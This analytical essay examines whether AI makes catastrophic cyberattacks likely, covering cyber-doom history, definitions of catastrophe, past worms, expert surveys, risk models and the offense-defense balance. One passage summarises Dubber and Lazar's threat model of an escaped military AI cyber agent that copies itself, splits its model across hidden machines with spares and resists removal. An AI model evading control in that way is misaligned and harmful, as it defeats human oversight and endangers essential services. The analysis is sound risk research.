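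Those who brought up AI were mostly commentators and Binance itself. In *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), a guest predicted a wave of AI attacks. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told an interviewer that AI was making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). He had a motive to think so, since a company looks less careless if its attackers had a new tool. Binance's remedy was to spend more on AI-based detection and set up a fund for security research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*.

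So the people who responded treated the theft first as a crime and then as a security failure. They gave much less attention to AI, and none of them asked the companies that develop AI models to do anything.

This is weak evidence of habituation, because the investigators may simply have been right. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, thought the thieves had probably used AI to improve their methods but found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack. The laundering was automated, probably under human supervision. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said the methods included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. In his view, none of these needed an AI model. The new element was the hackers' use of one of Binance's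 internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers.

Three federal agencies got involved within days of the theft, and rival companies froze funds almost at once. A familiar kind of crime can get a fast and expensive response if someone already has the job of responding, but it doesn't prompt people to ask whether the technology behind it is dangerous in some new way. A better test would be an equally large theft that an AI system had mostly carried out by itself.

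### Cyber as weather

People can also grow used to harm before it happens. In November 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, reported on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, all of whom expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. They described 2027 as the year when cyber would become like weather, with outages that people would have to learn to live with. Even the best case was regular outages and small scares, such as a day without bank access or air travel. Many of the failures would come from rushed repairs. The columnists thought recent disruptions, including one that grounded flights, had mostly come from organisations trying to secure their systems against future attacks.

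The weather comparison fits habituation in one respect, which is that people prepare for storms without holding anyone responsible for them. An official who thinks of AI hacking this way will buy better defences but may never ask what the model developers should have done. That attitude would make cyber risk less likely to pass the second test for an entry point, whether a danger produces duties for AI developers, however frightened the official was.

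But these leaders were frightened. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, was managing its money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. Two days later, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called AI's risks a problem of today, if not a crisis. People could evidently expect disruption to become routine and still be alarmed by it.

### Thirty years of "the day after"

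Scholars use the term cyber-doom rhetoric for warnings that a cyberattack will soon cause a national catastrophe. The genre is almost as old as the public internet. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Two years later John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, published *Cyberwar Is Coming!*

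RAND then turned the idea into a "day after" exercise. *An Exploration of Cyberspace Security R&D Investment Strategies for DARPA* (Robert Anderson and Anthony Hearn, 1996) describes it. Players first managed a future crisis in the Middle East, in which Iran attacked its neighbours and the United States through their computer networks. They then dealt with the aftermath, and finally returned to the present to decide what the government should do now. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the exercise to help it decide what security research to fund.

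Others followed. In Eligible Receiver, a secret 1997 exercise that tested real computers, an NSA team broke into Pentagon networks with publicly available tools. In Cyber ShockWave, in 2010, former officials played a government in crisis for a television audience. The most famous warning came on 11 October 2012, when Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, spoke in New York of a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor". He described attackers derailing passenger trains, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He also wanted Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that had stalled in the Senate two months earlier.

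By then scholars had started to dispute the warnings. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Thomas Rid (2012) defined an act of war as potentially violent, a means to an end, and political in its aim. He argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions. He classed politically motivated attacks as sophisticated forms of sabotage, espionage or subversion, and expected that to continue.

Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary, because the victim can repair or replace the systems. An attacker who wants to change the balance of power therefore has to follow up with conventional force while the victim is weak. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to buy time for a military campaign across the Pacific. A cyber Pearl Harbor without such a campaign would merely provoke the United States, so a country would try it only if it were ready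 to fight the American military anyway.

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared the consequences predicted in cyber-doom scenarios with what had happened in blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities. He found that people had seldom panicked as the scenarios assumed, and that societies had been more resilient than planners expected.

Rid and Gartzke were writing about war between states, so their arguments do not rule out a great deal of harm from other sources. A criminal gang can do harm without a follow-up invasion, and so can an AI agent that crashes a hospital's records while trying to finish a job. Lawson's argument covers more cases because it concerns the victims, so it applies regardless of who the attacker is.

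### The rehearsals of October 2026

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published on 9 October 2026, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were also anticipating a catastrophic AI event and privately rehearsing for the political revolt that would follow. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected something major within six to twelve months. The planning centred on educating members of Congress, because the executives wanted to influence the laws passed after the event. OpenAI said that it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

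Five days later, Lawson (2026) replied in *The Day After 2* that cyber policy had followed this script for thirty years. In the script, catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward unless fear of the scenario leads it to act sooner. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence for the threat. Lawson traced the "day after" label to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which about 100 million Americans watched and which Ronald Reagan said had affected his thinking. He also noted that the United States was by then at war with Iran, as in RAND's scenario, and that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

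Lawson objected to exercises that are also meant to persuade, which he compared to a company's marketing, but not to planning itself. He is right that a scenario is not evidence, because imagining a blackout in detail does not show how likely one is. Such scenarios are still common. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens in 2030 with the power out, the banks shut and the ventilators about to fail.

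Tom Johansmeyer had made a similar complaint about AI in 2025, in *AI and Cyber*, a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI. He thought fear of AI hacking was developing in the same way as fear of cyberwar, and he took the repeated "could" and "may" in the warnings as a sign that the people giving them had little experience to go on. He thought AI was unlikely to change the situation.

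### Does the record still count when the technology changes?

One reply is that the old warnings were about old technology. In February 2026, before Anthropic began to give organisations access to Claude Mythos, the former officials and experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) described how AI might turn manageable intrusions into large-scale crises by making existing tools faster and more numerous. If they are right, thirty years without such a crisis are weak evidence about the next five, because the threat has changed.

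The strength of this reply depends on why the predictions failed. If attackers wanted to cause a catastrophe but lacked the skill or the staff, AI removes that obstacle and the record loses most of its value as evidence. If the capable attackers were states with no reason to try, as Gartzke argued, AI matters mainly because it might give similar abilities to people with less to lose. If societies recover from blackouts better than planners think, AI changes much less, unless it lets attackers hit many systems at once or keep breaking them during the repairs. All three probably played some part. Better hacking tools weaken the first reason directly and the second somewhat, so the years without a catastrophe should still reassure people, but less than they used to.

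Anyone warning of cyber catastrophe could have argued that this time the technology was different. Schwartau could have said it about networks in 1991, and Panetta about the new generation of cyber weapons in 2012. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that capabilities have changed. There was not much in 2023, so an official who discounted a warning about AI hacking was being fairly sensible. By late 2026 there was a lot more, and Johansmeyer's point about "could" and "may" was much weaker.

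Someone who predicts disaster every year gives no information about this year. That is a good reason to stop listening to them, but not to think disaster has become less likely. People do seem to confuse the two. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, more people were killed or injured in areas where a larger share of previous warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. False alarms therefore do make warnings less credible, at least when people can check them within the hour. Warnings of cyber catastrophe rarely come with a date, so they are harder to prove wrong.

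### What officials did with the warnings

No known memo, testimony or interview shows an official dismissing a warning about AI hacking because cyber harm was routine or because earlier warnings had not come true. VandeHei and Allen wrote that until about October 2026 the White House and Congress had concentrated on safety regulation and data centres, and had paid less attention to imminent cyber risks. They did not say why, and crowded agendas would explain this as well as fatigue would.

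The closest thing to direct evidence dates from 2015 and does not concern AI. That February, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that the likelihood of a catastrophic cyberattack from any particular actor was remote. He expected a continuing series of low-to-moderate attacks whose damage would add up, rather than a "Cyber Armageddon". He based this on a judgement about America's adversaries and did not mention boredom or past false alarms. He also put cyber first in his survey of global threats. If British and American officials still thought this way in 2023, they would have taken warnings that AI would make cyberattacks worse to mean more of a problem they already had.

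The doom warnings had not failed politically either. Congress did not pass Panetta's bill, but the bill's opponents, including the US Chamber of Commerce, mainly objected to the burden on business. President Obama signed an executive order on protecting critical infrastructure four months after Panetta's speech, and Congress created CISA in 2018. Three decades of predictions that had not come true apparently did not prevent new agencies and funding. In February 2026, the former officials and experts in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) agreed that a major AI-enabled attack was coming, so at least these veterans of the earlier warnings had not become sceptics.

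The credibility explanation looks weaker still because biology had false alarms too. In December 2008 a congressional commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned in *World at Risk* that, unless governments acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack came, yet ministers and senators listened in 2023 when AI companies warned of one. Habituation fits this comparison better, since people regularly encounter cyberattacks but not biological ones. But by 2023 officials had also just lived through a pandemic that killed millions of people, and they had no comparable memory of a cyberattack.

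## Could a cyberattack cause harm on a catastrophic scale?

Officials in 2023 who compared hacking with the recent pandemic might reasonably have concluded that there was a limit to the damage hacking could do, and that AI would bring more attacks but no catastrophe. Whether they were right depends partly on how much harm an attack can do and partly on what counts as a catastrophe. Definitions of catastrophe written between 2023 and 2026 varied widely.

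### Four definitions of catastrophe

In its first safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

California's legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it the following month, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a "critical harm" if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the damage from a series of attacks could be added together. For CBRN weapons, only mass casualties counted. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, separated the two even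 more sharply, measuring the harm from cyberattacks only in dollars and the harm from CBRN weapons only in casualties.

The second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and set the same threshold for every kind of harm it covered. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An earlier draft had set the number of people at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

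*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI experts, sets the highest bar for deaths. It defines an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. After a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion, partly because some of the risks on their list were already causing more damage than that every year.

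These definitions imply very different exchange rates between money and lives. Under SB 53, $20 million of damage counts for as much as one death or serious injury. For Anthropic, the figure is very roughly $100 million per death. In the survey it is $100,000, far below the $10 million or more at which American regulators usually value preventing a death. Because cyberattacks mostly cost money, they can reach the survey's threshold much more easily than a danger that mostly kills people.

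### Two worms and some hospitals

The two most expensive cyberattacks on record, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in May and June 2017. Both were worms, malicious programs that copy themselves between computers without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry, which came from North Korea, locked files around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to the networks of multinational companies and wiped their computers too.

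In the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, put the combined cost at over $10 billion. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) put it at more than $14 billion.

The best available figure for deaths from cyberattacks comes from a 2023 University of Minnesota study, cited by Martin, which estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021. The full toll was probably higher, because Medicare is a federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The toll is also uncertain, because the victims were already very ill and nobody can say for sure which of them would have lived without the attacks.

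| Definition | Deaths | Money | WannaCry and NotPetya | Medicare deaths, 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | No |
| SB 1047 | Mass casualties (no number given) | $500 million, from attacks on critical infrastructure | Very probably, on money | Unclear |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | Yes, on money | No, unless one attack caused nearly all of them |
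| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | No | No |

Neither worm used AI, so neither could have met the other conditions in these definitions. The comparison concerns only size.

SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident. At least one of the worms would still exceed the damage threshold, because if the two together cost more than $10 billion, one of them cost more than $5 billion, five times the threshold. The single-incident rule matters more for the hospital deaths. The estimate of 42 to 67 deaths includes the threshold of 50, but those deaths came from many separate attacks over six years. SB 1047 allowed a series of attacks to count together, so under that bill a lawyer could at least have argued that the deaths were mass casualties.

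The survey is less clear on this point. Experts had to judge outcomes over five years, and some may have added up losses over the whole period, which would make the threshold easier to reach. Ordinary internet fraud in one country would then count as a catastrophe, because at the 2025 rate the losses that Americans report to the FBI's internet crime centre would total about $104 billion over five years.

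Both worms pass the two Californian tests only because of the clauses on financial damage. No known cyberattack clearly passes any of the four tests on deaths alone. An official in 2023 therefore had two examples of a catastrophic cyberattack, but only if billions of dollars in damage counted as a catastrophe without mass death.

### Martin's equilibrium

Martin also tried to explain why cyberspace has produced so much harm but no catastrophe. He credits three conditions, which he collectively calls the digital security equilibrium.

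People do not leave human safety entirely to computers. Martin's example is the accidental failure of Britain's air traffic control system in August 2023. It caused mass cancellations, but every plane already in the air landed safely because pilots and controllers had backup communications and pilots could fly manually. Similarly, trains are supposed to stop when the signals fail. A hacker can therefore cause chaos in transport fairly easily, but not mass casualties. Martin thinks this holds in most sectors, but not in healthcare.

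Another condition is that few attackers have the most destructive tools. Teenagers can steal data, but sabotage on the level of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, takes years of preparation, skilled people, hidden infrastructure and some luck. The states that can manage it also have reasons to hold back. American officials believe China could launch devastating attacks on US infrastructure but probably wouldn't outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan.

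The last condition is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For example, both scan the internet for computers with known vulnerabilities, and the outcome depends on which side does it better and whether the computers' owners act on the defenders' warnings.

Martin thinks the scarcity of destructive tools is the safeguard that AI weakens most. AI makes attacks cheaper and easier, and some of the groups that might benefit, such as nihilistic terrorists, would not weigh the risk of retaliation as China does. He points to Pegasus, spyware of a quality once associated with the most capable states, which a private company sold to a wide range of customers. He expects the balance between attackers and defenders to hold if defenders keep up, but it is very uncertain whether they will. He thinks societies can choose to keep people in charge of safety, and he takes the slow, careful introduction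 of driverless cars as a sign that they are choosing sensibly.

In mid-2025 the scarcity had not yet ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a roundtable that July where about fifty experts broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental. Phishing and stolen passwords still paid well, so criminals had little reason to change their methods.

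Of Martin's conditions, the scarcity of tools limits the number of serious attacks, and manual backups limit how many people each attack kills. If AI removed only the scarcity, the likely result would be many more attacks that caused large financial losses, but few that killed people. The losses would probably reach the monetary thresholds long before deaths reached the thousands.

The argument about manual backups is weaker for equipment that is dangerous to stop, such as a water pump or a ventilator, than for a train, which is safe once it stops. Martin makes an exception for healthcare, and there is a decent case for also exempting electricity and water, at least in very hot or cold weather.

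### Attacks that broke things

A few cyberattacks have caused physical damage or cut off essential services. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made uranium centrifuges spin at destructive speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It probably ruined about a thousand centrifuges. In 2014 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency reported that hackers had seriously damaged a blast furnace at a steelworks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and switching it on by hand.

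The most worrying case for Martin's argument is Triton, a malicious program discovered at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The attackers targeted the safety controllers, which shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. They apparently made a mistake, the plant shut down safely, and the investigation that followed exposed them.

None of these four attacks is known to have killed anyone. They do show that code can wreck machinery, but each hit one site or region, and the better-documented ones took skilled teams a long time.

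Accidents give some idea of what a larger attack might do. In August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. If an AI system acting alone had caused that blackout, the death toll would have met SB 53's threshold for deaths but fallen far short of Anthropic's figure of thousands.

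Insurers have modelled much worse cyberattacks. *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes malware that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. It estimates the loss to the American economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2023 Lloyd's modelled an attack on a major financial payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

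Any of these figures would meet every monetary threshold in the table. But they describe hypothetical scenarios and depend mostly on assumptions about how many machines fail and for how long. They are better evidence that catastrophic losses are conceivable than that they are likely.

Insurers have acted on the worry, however. From March 2023, Lloyd's required its members' standard cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers worry because a worm, unlike a typical factory fire, could ruin thousands of customers on the same day.

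### What a pathogen can do that a worm cannot

Computer worms spread by themselves, much faster than pathogens do, although self-spreading is the usual reason given for treating biology differently. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers within days. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm and lost control of it, and it clogged a large part of the early internet. The experts at the 2025 roundtable cited it as a case of people losing control of even very simple software.

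The larger difference is in what happens after infection. A company can wipe an infected computer and restore its files from a backup, if it has one. A patch works at once on every machine that receives it, and two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released one that would have stopped it. Within hours of the attack, a British researcher halted most of the spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. There is no equivalent for a new virus in people. Vaccines for Covid-19 took most of a year, which was exceptionally fast, and many people died before they were available.

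Biology also has precedents for mass death. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, enough to meet the death criterion in every definition above. An engineered pathogen that spread as easily could plausibly kill as many people or more.

Someone who judged the two dangers only by what attackers had done would have worried more about hacking than about biological attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, far fewer than the low estimate of deaths from ransomware in hospitals. The case for putting biology first rests on the worst harm it could do, and natural pandemics have shown how great that is. No natural event shows how much harm cyberattacks could do, so estimates of their worst case have to come from models and arguments.

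Systems can't always be restored quickly, because a cyberattack can also destroy equipment. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. A large power transformer can take a year or more to replace. If an attack destroyed many transformers at once, the grid could eventually be repaired, but people would die in the meantime.

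### An agent that nobody can remove

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, make the fullest argument that a cyberattack could be catastrophic. They write about military AI cyber agents, systems that plan and carry out attacks with no human involved. In mid-2025, they knew of no public evidence that any country had used one.

Their argument starts by comparing software with armed robots. A robot that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the harm is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Software needs neither fuel nor ammunition, and it can copy itself.

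They then argue that states will build such agents to coerce other countries by threatening their electricity, fuel and water supplies. An agent could also act as a "dead hand", striking back automatically if an enemy destroyed its owner's government or cut it off from the internet. That would appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition would push states to deploy agents before testing them properly, which makes an escape more likely.

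An escaped agent could spread copies of itself around the world. It could also split its AI model into pieces and run them on many machines, with spares so that it kept working if defenders found some of them. Defenders would have to find every piece to be sure they had removed it. Dubber and Lazar think that removing such an agent completely might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

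They answer three objections:

- Critics might say that AI agents are too fragile to survive without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are unusually easy for software to understand, because all traffic follows published rules. WannaCry and NotPetya were tiny programs that could not adapt at all, and they still did billions of dollars of damage.
- A large AI model might be easy to spot as it moved between networks. But thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced organisations without anyone noticing in time. An agent could also put full copies only on powerful machines that nobody was watching, and leave very small programs elsewhere.
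- Governments could agree on a ban. Dubber and Lazar doubt that one would work, because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a country that showed inspectors its exploits would make them worthless. Code also leaks. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and both of the 2017 worms used one of them.

They concede that a model spread over distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

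Dubber and Lazar explain well why such an agent would be hard to remove, but they say less about how much damage it would do. They take their definition of catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who required "enormous losses" without giving a figure, and they do not estimate deaths or costs. Posner put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, near the bottom of his scale. No cyberattack has come anywhere near that toll, so an escaped agent would have to be far more destructive than any past cyberattack to meet his definition.

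But persistence weakens the main reassurance about cyberattacks, that people can repair the systems afterwards. Ukraine's engineers got the power back in hours because they could work around the attackers. An agent that kept returning could break the system again after each repair. The best answer is to run essential services without the infected computers, as Dubber and Lazar recommend, using manual controls and paper backups. They and Martin mostly agree about what protects people, but disagree about how far countries can count on these precautions being in place, since Dubber and Lazar think infrastructure operators have often skipped them to save money.

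### When many things fail together

A brief attack can be catastrophic if it hits enough places at once. Many organisations use the same few suppliers of software and cloud computing, so one flaw can affect all of them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated the direct cost to large American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike had made a mistake and withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, whereas an attacker would have tried to make the damage last.

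Essential services also depend on each other. Without electricity, water pumps stop and shops cannot take card payments. Hospitals have generators, but the generators need fuel, and delivering fuel takes working pumps and telephones. Martin raises a version of this worry when he mentions Colonial Pipeline, which shut down fuel deliveries to much of the US East Coast for several days in 2021 after a ransomware attack. The country coped, but he doubts anyone would want to see several such incidents at once.

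Manual backups may help less in this case than Martin's examples suggest. Britain could land its planes by hand in 2023 because everything else was working. A country has a limited number of engineers who can drive to a substation, and they need working phones and petrol to do it. This is probably the most plausible route to thousands of deaths from a cyberattack, though there is little evidence about how likely it is.

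### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and again assuming that both would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

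Cyberattacks fell into a category called "weapons & cyberattacks". On average the experts gave it a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, and 12% with the pragmatic efforts. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included this category, more than included any other.

Readers can learn very little about cyberattacks alone from these numbers, because the category also covers autonomous weapons, powerful explosives and all of CBRN. An expert who feared only engineered pandemics and one who feared only hacking could have given the same answer. The definition of catastrophe was also broad. A loss of $100 billion with no deaths would have counted, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened by describing harm that could kill millions.

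The percentages may also be too high. Even with the pragmatic efforts, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests they were reluctant to give any risk a very low number. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is still decent evidence that, a few months before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, many informed people did not regard catastrophe as far-fetched.

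### Building an estimate from parts

Instead of asking for one overall judgement, researchers can break a cyber risk into pieces and estimate each separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to sabotage of the power grid. The basic sum is:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

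One of their examples concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their files and lock the originals. To count these gangs, the team started with about 80 that seemed suitable. They kept the 40% that both steal and lock files, and then the 29% of those that get in through a software vulnerability, which left about ten gangs.

The team roughly estimated the number of attempted attacks per year in three ways. Based on the working days each attack takes, a gang that size could probably attempt 150. Past numbers of successful attacks suggested about 350. A gang that needed one paid ransom a month to stay motivated would have to attempt about 400, if 10% of attacks succeeded and 30% of those victims paid. The team settled on 200 because they trusted the calculation from working days most.

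Ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year, with a 10% success rate, would carry out 200 successful attacks a year. If each did $1 million of damage (a figure invented to complete the calculation), the expected loss would be $200 million a year. But the team thought there might be as few as one such gang or as many as 40, each making anywhere from 75 to 500 attempts. At the same success rate, those ranges give between about eight and 2,000 successful attacks a year.

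An attack has several steps and fails if any one of them fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. Modest help from AI can therefore matter a lot. An attack with ten steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raised each step to 90%, the attack would succeed about 35% of the time.

To estimate AI's effect, the team used two standard sets of hacking tasks. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number in the ransomware example would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task. Consulting experts on all nine kinds of attack would have taken too long, so for the others they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different specialists. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

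The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine cases. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, it appeared to lower the expected loss. Murray and colleagues thought this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled hackers, and partly because those experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. In the ransomware example, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

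Their models have a more basic limitation for assessing catastrophe, which is that they estimate only average yearly financial losses. The same average could come from thousands of small attacks or one enormous one. In the most destructive of the nine scenarios, a state attacks a large part of the American power grid, aiming to do billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain. None of the scenarios includes an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible.

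## Does AI help defenders enough to weaken the case for alarm?

Estimates of what attackers gain from AI leave out defenders, who can use the same models. A model that can find a vulnerability in a hospital's records system can find it for a criminal gang or for the company that wrote the software. If the company finds the flaw first and issues a patch, the gang has one fewer way in. Withholding the model from everyone may leave the flaw in place until someone else finds it.

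This is a reason to worry less only if defenders can repair what they find before attackers strike, and if restricting the model would hinder defenders more than attackers. The second condition could easily hold, because security firms and software makers mostly follow an AI company's rules, while criminals can lie about who they are, steal an account or use a model from a less careful company.

### Why people say this about software more than pathogens

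People make the same argument about biology. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) describes a typical online exchange in which one person fears that AI will help anyone make a biological weapon, and another replies that he will ask his own AI for a vaccine.

The argument that AI also helps defenders is weaker for biology than for software, because a patch can reach machines far faster than a vaccine can reach people. Software makers can also change the system under attack, which nobody can do quickly with the human immune system.

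Restrictions on AI models also hinder defenders much more in cybersecurity than in biosecurity. Software makers looking for flaws need much the same skills as attackers, so a model that refuses to hunt for vulnerabilities is of little use to them. Most protections against a pandemic, such as vaccines, masks and early detection, don't require step-by-step help with building a weapon, so an AI company can refuse to give that help without taking much away from public health.

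Tabarrok was relaxed about both dangers. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, he argued that attackers and defenders in both cybersecurity and biosecurity had become far more capable over the past century without the balance between them shifting much. Cullen O'Keefe objected in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that the long-run rate of deaths in conflict, one of Tabarrok's main pieces of evidence, does not measure that balance. Even if Tabarrok was right, his argument applies equally to pathogens and hacking, so it gives no reason to worry less about one than the other.

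### A model of the race to find flaws

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of war have used the idea since the 1970s, usually to ask whether a period's weapons favour the invader or the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes when both sides put in more effort, which is roughly what better AI tools allow them to do.

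Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, the vulnerabilities that a software maker does not know about. Suppose a system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the defender misses a share of (N − D)/N. So, as long as neither side has found everything:

expected zero-days for the attacker = A × (N − D)/N

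With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. As they search more thoroughly, the defender finds more of the flaws the attacker has found, until the attacker has none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an army can slip through gaps in a thin line until the defender has enough troops to fill them. They left attacks with pathogens to future work. It is hard to see how a defender could do the equivalent of finding every flaw in biology, since nobody can list every possible pathogen and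 protect against each one.

The model generously assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, although programmers add them all the time. It also treats the two searches as unrelated, but if both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find more of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous, and that the long-term effect would favour defenders only if they could find most of their flaws faster than new ones arrived.

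The most important assumption for 2026 is that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it. If both sides find the same ten flaws but the defender repairs only one, the attacker can still use nine. Unless defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker, even up to the point where both find every flaw. The good final outcome for defenders in the table therefore depends on how fast people fix flaws, which better searching does not speed up by itself.

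### Two assessments from 2025

Analysts who looked closely at the question in 2025 did not think AI's help to defenders had settled it. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) judged that AI had helped defenders on balance up to then. Security teams had long used it to screen far more traffic and files than people could read, and to respond to attacks as they happened. But he gave reasons why this could reverse.

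One of Withers's concerns was cost. Older security software was cheap to run, but the most capable AI models need a lot of computing power, especially on long tasks. A defender has to pay to check all its systems, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. Another concern was that AI might eventually carry out whole attacks at machine speed, which would make the attacks more useful in a war and leave people less time to de-escalate. Withers also thought unreliable AI would hurt defenders more than attackers. A hospital can't accept a security system that occasionally shuts down a ward's computers by mistake, but a ransomware gang whose tool fails can try another victim.

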